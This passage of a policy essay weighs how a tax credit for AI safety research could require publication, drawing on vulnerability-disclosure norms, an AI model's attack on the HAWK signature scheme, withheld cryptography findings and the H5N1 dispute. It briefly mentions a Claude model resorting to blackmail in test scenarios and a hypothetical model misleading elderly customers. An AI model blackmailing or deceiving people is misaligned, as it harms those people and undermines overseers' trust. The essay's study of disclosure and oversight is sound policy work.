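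These arguments are strongest for a flaw that attackers could find and defenders could fix. They are weak for a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, because outside readers can't fix the biological weaknesses that such a weapon exploits. Specialists should still check the result, but a few vetted ones can do that without a public paper.

### Fixed delays for software flaws

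Computer security researchers have a standard compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the company that makes the software, give it a set time to produce a patch, and then publish.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Under a policy adopted in 2021, if the company produces a patch in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the company gets only seven days to fix it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally allowed 45 days by default.

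The team generally publishes at the deadline whether or not a patch exists, because a company that could postpone publication indefinitely would have little reason to hurry. In terms of the table, a private warning that nobody acts on has the same result as telling no one.

In 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. The public then knows a problem exists and can hold the company to the deadline.

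A 90-day delay in publication would suit many attacks on AI models that developers run on their own servers. It would make less sense for an attack on an open model, since some copies will never be fixed. A delay would only postpone the harm from publishing details that would help someone make a weapon.

### HAWK and the December findings

Two 2026 decisions about cryptography show how much depends on what defenders need to know. Both came from testing what AI models can do, a common form of safety research.

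HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message is authentic. Its designers had entered it in a National Institute of Standards and Technology competition for schemes that could withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review, but no working system used it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but designers would have to double HAWK's key size to restore the intended security.

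Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. On July 28 it published a full paper, with code demonstrating the attack. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

Publishing was an easy choice because attackers had nothing to break into, and withdrawing a candidate was far easier than replacing a standard. The designers and NIST also needed the details to judge how serious the weakness was. Secrecy would not have lasted either. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Knowing that an attack existed may have helped that person.

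In its July post, Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. A version of that question had arisen by December 2, when the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

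Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

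This time, a great many systems were potentially at risk, and repairs would be slow. Anthropic and OpenAI have sped up their plans but still don't expect to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography until the first half of 2027. But defenders could begin without knowing how the attack worked, because NIST had already published replacement standards that don't share the weaknesses. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the change and listed encryption methods to remove. A paper explaining the attack could have helped attackers a lot while adding little to those instructions.

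Companies should not necessarily withhold every weakness in a system people use, because the size of the weakness matters as well as the number of people who depend on the system. On November 30, Anthropic published papers on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the papers weakened that mathematics only slightly, and the company saw no real-world risk.

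The December secrecy also had drawbacks. Rumours were already circulating in November, when researchers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members advise on how to disclose a break. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes speculation about what the official statements left out, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

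Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that organisations will rush the change, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that, which is part of the problem with leaving disclosure decisions to companies and intelligence agencies.

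The secrecy was also incomplete, because telling people to replace an algorithm hints at what is wrong with it. Soghoian notes that one cryptographer tried to infer the likely target from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance flagged.

Withholding the method still looks right. Refusing to name the algorithms is harder to defend, because organisations need to know what to replace first, although naming them would also show attackers where to search. Either way, the secrecy should have an end date, because two companies found such weaknesses separately and a third may well do the same. The two companies' joint statement gave no date for releasing the details.

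### When review comes too late

A dispute over bird flu shows what can happen when officials don't consider publication until the research is finished. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread among people. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects.

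The government's biosecurity advisory board examined the work only after the teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Public health researchers with a good reason to see the full papers were still supposed to get them, but there was no workable system for deciding who qualified and sending the papers securely.

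In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June. Meanwhile, flu researchers had begun a pause on such experiments that lasted about a year. The US government also introduced a policy of checking certain kinds of federally funded research for these risks, including projects already under way.

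The board may have been right to allow publication, since the papers could help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. But by the time it was asked, the experiments were over, and the authors, editors and reviewers had copies of the results. Officials could no longer change the experiments' design or agree in advance who would receive which parts of the results.

A tax credit could delay the review even further. A company might file its return months after finishing a study, when it had already published the dangerous details or let a useful warning go out of date. Before starting the riskiest work, the company would need a release plan and a secure way to share whatever it withheld. The comparison with bird flu is limited because the altered virus was dangerous whether or not anyone published a paper. Most AI safety research creates nothing comparable, so there is no reason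 to put every project through the same review.

### What the credit would reward

Under a strict publication condition, a company that withholds a dangerous finding loses the credit. If the HAWK attack, which cost $100,000, had qualified for a 25% credit, Anthropic would have received $25,000. It would have received nothing for the December findings, even though they gave the government a reason to replace weak cryptography sooner.

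A sum like $25,000 is unlikely to tempt anyone to release a dangerous paper. The temptation is much greater if a company must publish all its safety research to receive any credit. Matrix would then lose $10 million by withholding the details of a single attack, so its managers would have a strong reason to persuade themselves that the details were harmless. They could also stop doing research that might produce dangerous results, which includes some of the most useful safety research. If Matrix dropped a $2 million study of whether its model could help with weapons, it would lose the $500,000 credit for that study but protect the other $9.5 million.

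A loose exemption creates the opposite problem. Suppose a company can keep the credit while withholding any result it labels dangerous. If Matrix found that its model misleads elderly customers about money, it could call the finding security-sensitive and avoid bad publicity without losing the credit. It could do the same with a profitable training method. Outsiders would struggle to challenge the label, because the evidence they need is in the withheld paper. A more honest competitor that published a similar finding would receive the same credit but also the bad publicity.

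An embarrassing result hurts the company when customers, journalists or regulators learn the conclusion, while a dangerous one usually hurts the public when someone uses the details. This difference makes it easier to test a company's excuse that a result is too dangerous to publish. Anthropic's finding that Claude resorted to blackmail in test scenarios was embarrassing, but a criminal could do very little with it. Matrix could likewise report how often its model misleads elderly customers without publishing the conversations that led it to do so.

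A company should therefore need a much better reason to hide the conclusion as well as the details. Sometimes it will have one, since news that an attack exists can prompt other people to look for it. But Anthropic and OpenAI told the public in December that they had found weaknesses, even though these were in cryptography that protects the internet.

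## How could a publication condition be written and enforced?

A publication condition has to let a company withhold dangerous details without letting it withhold whatever it likes. That depends mostly on how the rules specify what the company must release, by when, who reads it, and what happens to the tax credit if it never publishes the results. Americans for Responsible Innovation would leave much of this to the Treasury and the IRS.

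Two 2026 proposals on research standards answer many of these questions, although neither deals with tax. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out eight principles for safety researchers, on matters such as openness, full reporting and independent checks. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, that claim a leading model is safe enough.

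### What the company would have to release

A company should have to publish a report on every project that earns the credit, including those that fail. If the rule required only that it publish papers, the company could choose which projects to write about.

To make the publication condition enforceable, companies could register each project above a certain cost before starting it, much as sponsors register clinical trials. The entry would state the question, the planned method and the main outcome. Competitors could learn from these details, so the agency that keeps the register could publish only the number of projects and seal the rest until each report is due.

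Reports need enough detail for someone else to test the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors complete a "claim inventory", which lists each safety claim in the paper, the evidence needed to check it and how much of that evidence is public. Suppose Matrix reports that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests. To check that figure, other researchers need the requests, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. They also need to know whether Matrix tested the model alone or with the filters that customers would encounter. An inventory suits a tax rule because an official with no technical training can see when a claim has no code attached.

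Navaie's full standard would be too strict for a tax rule, because it would probably deny the credit to most of the safety research that companies now publish. The standard asks researchers to report failures alongside successes and to choose their main outcomes in advance. When Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers against its eight principles, every paper got zero for full reporting. In a separate pilot of ten papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. These samples are tiny, and one person did most of the scoring.

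A better idea in the same proposal is to set stricter requirements when more depends on the result. Researchers doing early, exploratory work have to label their guesses and list their uncertainties. A claim that a method reduces deception needs an independent replication or a serious attempt to refute it. A tax credit could use a similar scale without making the company wait for outsiders to replicate its work. For a failed $300,000 experiment, two pages on what the team tried, at what scale and why it stopped would give other laboratories most of what they need. For a training method that Matrix cites as a reason to release a model, the report should include code, test data and results at several model sizes.

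Companies should be able to keep model weights and customers' data private. Beyond that, the rule could borrow the IRS's test for tax-exempt institutes and require companies to publish substantially all the useful information from their research.

### Why counting papers would fail

A rule that rewarded the number of papers would be very easy to exploit. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. In October it limited each submitter to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv has seen more "thin papers of narrow scope", more studies split into several articles, and more dense papers written by AI.

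The cap wouldn't stop a company from padding its output. It applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. A team of 30 could still submit 60 papers a month.

If the credit depends on the cost of a registered project, a company earns no more credit for ten thin papers about the project than for one good report. Companies could still submit a vague report, however.

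Requiring acceptance by a journal or conference would remove some weak papers, but it would also exclude useful ones. Reviewers often reject sound work because its results are unsurprising, as they are in many failed experiments. Conferences are also struggling with the number of submissions. ICLR, a large AI conference, rejected without full review a quarter of last year's submissions from teams that included no reviewer. It is limiting such submissions for 2027 because many clearly contain low-quality or AI-generated material, though it says others were excellent.

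### Where and how soon

The simplest place to publish is a free public archive run by a government agency. The company would meet its deadline on the day it deposits the report. Relying on arXiv alone would be risky, because its volunteer moderators can decline papers and their backlog has delayed some good ones by days or weeks. A company shouldn't lose $1 million because of such a delay. It could also post the report on arXiv or send it to a journal.

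A deadline of six months after the project ends would probably give most teams enough time to write up their work, though fast-moving topics may need a shorter one. The deadline can't depend only on when the company declares a project finished, because some companies would avoid publishing by never doing so. The rule could also require a company to file a report after two years of work at the latest, even if the research is continuing.

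Publication delays for security reasons need their own limit. For an attack that the developer can fix, 90 days would match the usual practice for disclosing software flaws. A longer delay should require a new decision by someone outside the company.

### Allowing companies to withhold dangerous details

Navaie offers a four-level disclosure ladder for results that researchers can't release in full. The last column below adds one way a tax credit could treat each level.

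| Level | What the researchers release | Possible tax treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, lawful data, the testing procedure and overall results | Full credit |
| Public with redactions | The same material without details such as attack prompts, plus the reason for removing them | Full credit if an outside reviewer accepts the reason |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | Full credit for dangerous results, with a public summary |
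| Delayed release | The result's existence and the reason for the delay now, the rest later | Credit now, with recapture if the company misses the release date |

Navaie intends the ladder to protect trade secrets as well as the public, and compares AI companies to drug companies, which publish trial plans and data on side effects but not how to make the drug. Protecting trade secrets makes sense in a voluntary code, where some disclosure is better than none, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a tax credit. Matrix could show a profitable training method to two vetted professors, hide it from its rivals and collect the full 25% credit. Controlled sharing should therefore earn the full credit only when publication would be dangerous.

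To establish the danger, a company could complete the form that Navaie proposes for each restriction. It describes:

- who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale
- how likely and how severe the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- which level of the ladder applies
- when someone will reconsider the decision

A public log would record what kind of material each company had withheld, until when, and who had approved it. Anyone could challenge an entry before a second committee, and at least half of that committee's members would have to be new to the case. The log would not reveal how to carry out an attack, but journalists could use it to ask why one developer had restricted, say, 40% of its research and another only 3%.

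Vishwarupe and colleagues also consider results that a company won't show even to a confidential reviewer. They would let authors mention such results as background but not use them to argue that a model is safe enough. The equivalent tax rule would deny credit to research that nobody outside the company may see. Some secrets are too sensitive to share widely, but a credit for them would rest entirely on the company's word.

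### Who would check

A tax authority can easily confirm that a report exists, but it would struggle to judge whether the report omits a step needed to make a method work, or whether redacted text contains instructions for making a weapon or a trade secret.

A US tax credit for storing carbon dioxide shows that even a simple technical condition can fail. Companies claiming it had to have a monitoring plan approved by the Environmental Protection Agency. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, examined claims for 2010 to 2019 and found that 10 of the 672 claimants accounted for 99.9% of the roughly $1 billion claimed. Only three of the ten had an approved plan when TIGTA checked, and the ten had claimed $894 million in total without one. Tax Controversy 360's *IRC 45Q Credit Under IRS Scrutiny* (2020) reports that the IRS had by then acted against four of the ten and disallowed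 about 60% of the improper credits.

The IRS only had to ask another agency whether a plan existed, which is far easier than judging a research report. But ten claimants are few enough to check every year, and an AI safety credit would probably be just as concentrated, so officials could examine every large claim before paying it.

*Research and development tax relief advance clearances* (2025), from Britain's tax authority, HMRC, reports that many respondents to a consultation complained that HMRC's caseworkers lacked the technical knowledge to assess research claims. HMRC has set up a panel of six independent experts in fields that include AI, but they advise on guidance and don't assess individual claims, as experts for a safety credit would need to do.

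In the United States, a technical agency such as NIST could issue a certificate for each completed report. The company would attach the certificate to its tax return, and the IRS would check the certificate number against NIST's list. Because the company would send its research directly to NIST, the agency wouldn't need access to confidential tax records.

NIST might be less suited to deciding which results are too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that a single reviewing body can run short of staff or expertise and can be disrupted by changes of government. They would spread confidential reviews among national AI safety institutes, independent evaluators and university laboratories. The conference would match each paper to a reviewer by subject, so authors couldn't seek out a lenient one.

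The proposed central panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. Members would step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or received money from the company in the past two. They would read sensitive material only on a secure system that logged their access, then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supported the claim. These rules would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models, which is a real drawback. But strict rules are easier to justify for a tax credit than for a conference, because the reviewers would see commercial secrets and decide who gets public money.

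Navaie's committee is less independent because the lead researcher sits on it and, when the knowledge is proprietary, the company's own safety team can replace the outside subject expert. An independent safety reviewer remains. This arrangement is too weak when the committee's approval could be worth $2 million to the company, though it might be adequate for a voluntary code.

Expert review would be affordable for large projects. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, that would cost $8,000 to $12,000, or about 3% to 5% of a 25% credit on a $1 million project. The same review would use up most or all of the credit on a $40,000 project, so small claims would need a single reviewer or a simpler test.

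Even experts won't always agree on how to judge a report. When two people applied Navaie's scoring system to the same three papers, they gave different scores about one time in six. Companies would appeal many such judgments if money depended on them. The tax rule should therefore rely on simple checks wherever possible, such as whether the report includes the test data, and use expert judgment only for redactions and suspected omissions.

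### Deciding before the research starts

The riskiest work needs a release plan before it starts, but HMRC's experience with advance decisions is mixed. Few companies used its existing advance service, which covers only small firms claiming for the first time, and some companies saw it as an early chance for officials to reject their claims.

Most respondents to HMRC's consultation preferred to get a decision after the research was under way but before they filed, because projects change. Larger businesses with complex projects saw more value in a decision before work started. A developer planning to test whether its model can help make a pathogen fits that description. HMRC planned to pilot a broader service in spring 2026 that would let companies ask about one specific issue, such as whether a project counts as research.

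A safety credit could make early approval voluntary for ordinary projects and compulsory for any project whose results the company might want to withhold. Some dangerous results will still come as a surprise. The company could ask for an urgent review when it finds one, and the publication deadline would pause until it had an answer.

### Attestation, audits and recapture

A named executive could sign a statement that each report is complete, and auditors could compare a sample of reports with the company's internal records. These checks would be needed because no panel could read every company's research closely enough to spot everything missing. Whether they work depends on how likely omissions are to be caught and how severe the consequences are.

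Suppose Matrix claims a $3 million credit on $12 million of research. It publishes a vague report that leaves out the useful parts, whose secrecy is worth $2 million. Ignoring any damage to its reputation, Matrix gains by cheating if:

value of secrecy > chance of getting caught × (credit + penalty)

If Matrix only has to repay the credit, the chance of getting caught must be above 67% to deter it. Adding a 20% penalty, the standard US rate for a substantial understatement of tax, lowers that threshold to 56%, and adding a penalty of twice the credit lowers it to 22%. Repayment alone is therefore a weak deterrent unless audits are very thorough. A large penalty would be unfair for an honest disagreement about details, so it should apply only when a company deliberately misleads the government.

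Navaie proposes choosing audits at random, which would make it harder for officials to single out a company they dislike. Authors would publish digital fingerprints of their files so that they couldn't quietly change the evidence later, and outsiders could report errors on a public page. If a university found that Matrix's code didn't produce the published result, everyone could see the complaint and whether Matrix answered it.

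Outsiders will rarely notice an experiment that a report never mentions, but employees may. In large cases, the IRS already pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what it recovers. The law could make clear that reporting a false statement about published research qualifies for these awards.

Penalties should also leave room for mistakes. Under the NeurIPS proposal, authors who justify secrecy poorly are first asked to revise. Those who refuse to release more must accept a weaker claim, and those who acted in bad faith have their paper rejected. A tax version could give a company 60 days to add missing material, then reduce the credit in proportion to what it still withheld. It could reserve full recapture, plus a penalty, for deception.

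### Credits claimed before results exist

Many projects produce no results in the year the company spends the money. The government could require the company to claim the credit in the year it publishes. The government would then have no credits to recapture, but a late credit is worth less, and a start-up may not survive the wait.

Paying the credit before publication helps start-ups, but if one doesn't publish, the government has to try to recover the money from a company that may no longer exist. The IRS also usually has three years after a company files its return to demand more tax. A long project followed by a delay in publication for security reasons could take longer, so the law would need to keep the government's claim open until the report appeared.

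A sensible compromise is to pay part of the credit when the company spends money on the research and the rest when it publishes the results. If a project fails, the company should still receive the full credit as long as it reports the failure. Otherwise companies would favour safe projects with predictable results, which need the subsidy least.

### Four designs compared

The choice of design can matter more than the size of the credit. With new invented figures, suppose Matrix's $40 million of safety research falls into three groups:

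- $20 million that it would publish without a subsidy
- $12 million that it would keep secret for commercial reasons, where secrecy is worth $2 million in total, including the saved cost of writing up
- $8 million that is too dangerous to publish, and that it won't publish under any design

Matrix can claim for each project separately, owes enough tax to use the credit, and does the same research in every case.

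| Design | Cost to the government | Research published | Research shared privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% credit with no condition | $10 million | $20 million | $0 |
| 25% credit for published research only | $8 million | $32 million | $0 |
| 15% base credit plus a 10-point publication bonus | $8 million | $20 million | $0 |
| 25% credit that accepts controlled sharing of dangerous work | $10 million | $32 million | $8 million |

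The unconditional credit covers 25% of all Matrix's research spending, so it gives Matrix no reason to publish more than it already does. If only published research qualifies, Matrix gains $3 million in credits by publishing its commercial secrets and loses $2 million by revealing them, so it publishes. The government also saves $2 million, but only because the dangerous research doesn't qualify. If Matrix responded by cutting that research, the loss could far outweigh the saving.

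The bonus costs the same $8 million and doesn't lead Matrix to publish anything more. Matrix gets $6 million from the base rate whether it publishes or not, plus $2 million for papers it would have published anyway. It would earn only another $1.2 million by releasing the secrets, which is less than keeping them is worth to it.

This result depends on the size of the bonus. A bonus works here if it exceeds 16.7 points, which is $2 million divided by $12 million, so the EU's 15-point bonus would fall just short. An 8% base with a 17-point bonus has the same top rate of 25%, but Matrix would publish $32 million of research under it, at a cost of about $8.6 million. The dangerous work would still earn 8%.

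Accepting controlled sharing as well as publication costs $2 million more than accepting publication alone. In return, vetted reviewers or a government agency see $8 million of research they would otherwise miss, and Matrix has no financial reason to drop that research or publish a dangerous paper.

The ranking depends on the value of the commercial secrets. Each cell below shows the cost to the government, then the amount of research published.

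| Value of secrecy | No condition | Published research only | Base plus bonus | With controlled sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million; $20 million | $8 million; $32 million | $9.2 million; $32 million | $10 million; $32 million |
| $2 million | $10 million; $20 million | $8 million; $32 million | $8 million; $20 million | $10 million; $32 million |
| $4 million | $10 million; $20 million | $5 million; $20 million | $8 million; $20 million | $7 million; $20 million |

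If secrecy is worth $1 million to Matrix, the 10-point bonus is enough to get it to disclose its secrets. If secrecy is worth $4 million, no design gets it to do so, though the design with controlled sharing still gives reviewers the dangerous results. The two designs that require disclosure cost less in that case because Matrix stops claiming the credit for its secret work.

The result also depends on how the value of secrecy is distributed across projects. Suppose the $12 million consists of three equal projects, and secrecy is worth $1.6 million for the first, $300,000 for the second and $100,000 for the third. A 25% credit is worth $1 million per project and the bonus $400,000, so either would be enough to get the second and third projects published, but not the first. Both designs then lead to $28 million of published research, although the bonus appeared to have no effect when the value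 was spread evenly.

The design with controlled sharing depends heavily on good reviewers. If Matrix could persuade them that its commercial secrets were dangerous, it would share those privately too. It would then collect the full $10 million and keep secrecy worth $2 million. Public research would fall from $32 million back to $20 million, no more than under the unconditional credit.

### When grants or prizes would be cheaper

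Under all four designs, the government pays Matrix $5 million for research it would have published anyway. With a credit for published research only, the government spends $8 million to get $12 million of additional research published, or 67 cents per dollar of research. If the government knew which results Matrix was withholding, it could buy their release for little more than $2 million, or about 17 cents per dollar.

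The government rarely knows what a laboratory's secrets are worth, so Matrix could exaggerate their value, or hold back papers it would have published anyway in order to sell them. An auction would help a little. Laboratories could offer results at a price, reviewers could judge their value in confidence, and the government could buy the best offers from a fixed budget. This would work best for useful methods that several laboratories had discovered separately, since each would know a rival might sell first.

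When the only obstacle to publication is the work of writing up the results, a small grant costs the government less than a tax credit. For the $400,000 study described earlier, the grant would cost $50,000 instead of $100,000.

A government that funds whole projects spends a dollar for each dollar of open research. A 25% credit costs less per dollar of newly published research unless companies would have published at least 75% of the credited work anyway. But this comparison leaves out an important benefit of grants, which can pay for research no company wants to do. A university might gladly study whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier if it had the money and access to the data.

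Grants can also pay people to check companies' claims. Navaie suggests that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent results. Diverting 5% of a $10 million credit would provide $500,000 for this work. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent check, so such checks might add more reliable knowledge than more papers would.

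Prizes suit problems with a clear test of success. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. The rules required something close to publication, as DARPA said the finalists' systems would be released under an approved open-source licence. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. CyberScoop reported that another $1.4 million was available to participants who could show their technology was in use in critical infrastructure.

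DiMolfetta (2025), in *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, reported that four systems were already open to the public when DARPA announced the winners in August 2025. In the final, the systems repaired 11 previously unknown flaws in Java code but none in C code. The winners still planned to invest in their systems or look for ways to sell them, so openness hadn't removed every commercial use.

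The public got working software from several teams for $8.5 million in final prizes, about the cost of one year's credit for Matrix. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for prizes, because it counts only the final round's prize money and not the cost of running the contest. The winning team combined universities with Samsung's research arm, and a small business came second. These teams had less to lose from openness than a leading AI developer would have from revealing how it trains its models.

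A similar prize could work for a detector of hidden deception, since judges could test it on models the contestants have never seen. It would work poorly for research into why models deceive, because nobody could write the winning conditions in advance. It also wouldn't reward a laboratory for reporting a danger the organisers hadn't thought of. A tax credit can pay for both kinds of work, as long as someone competent reads the reports.
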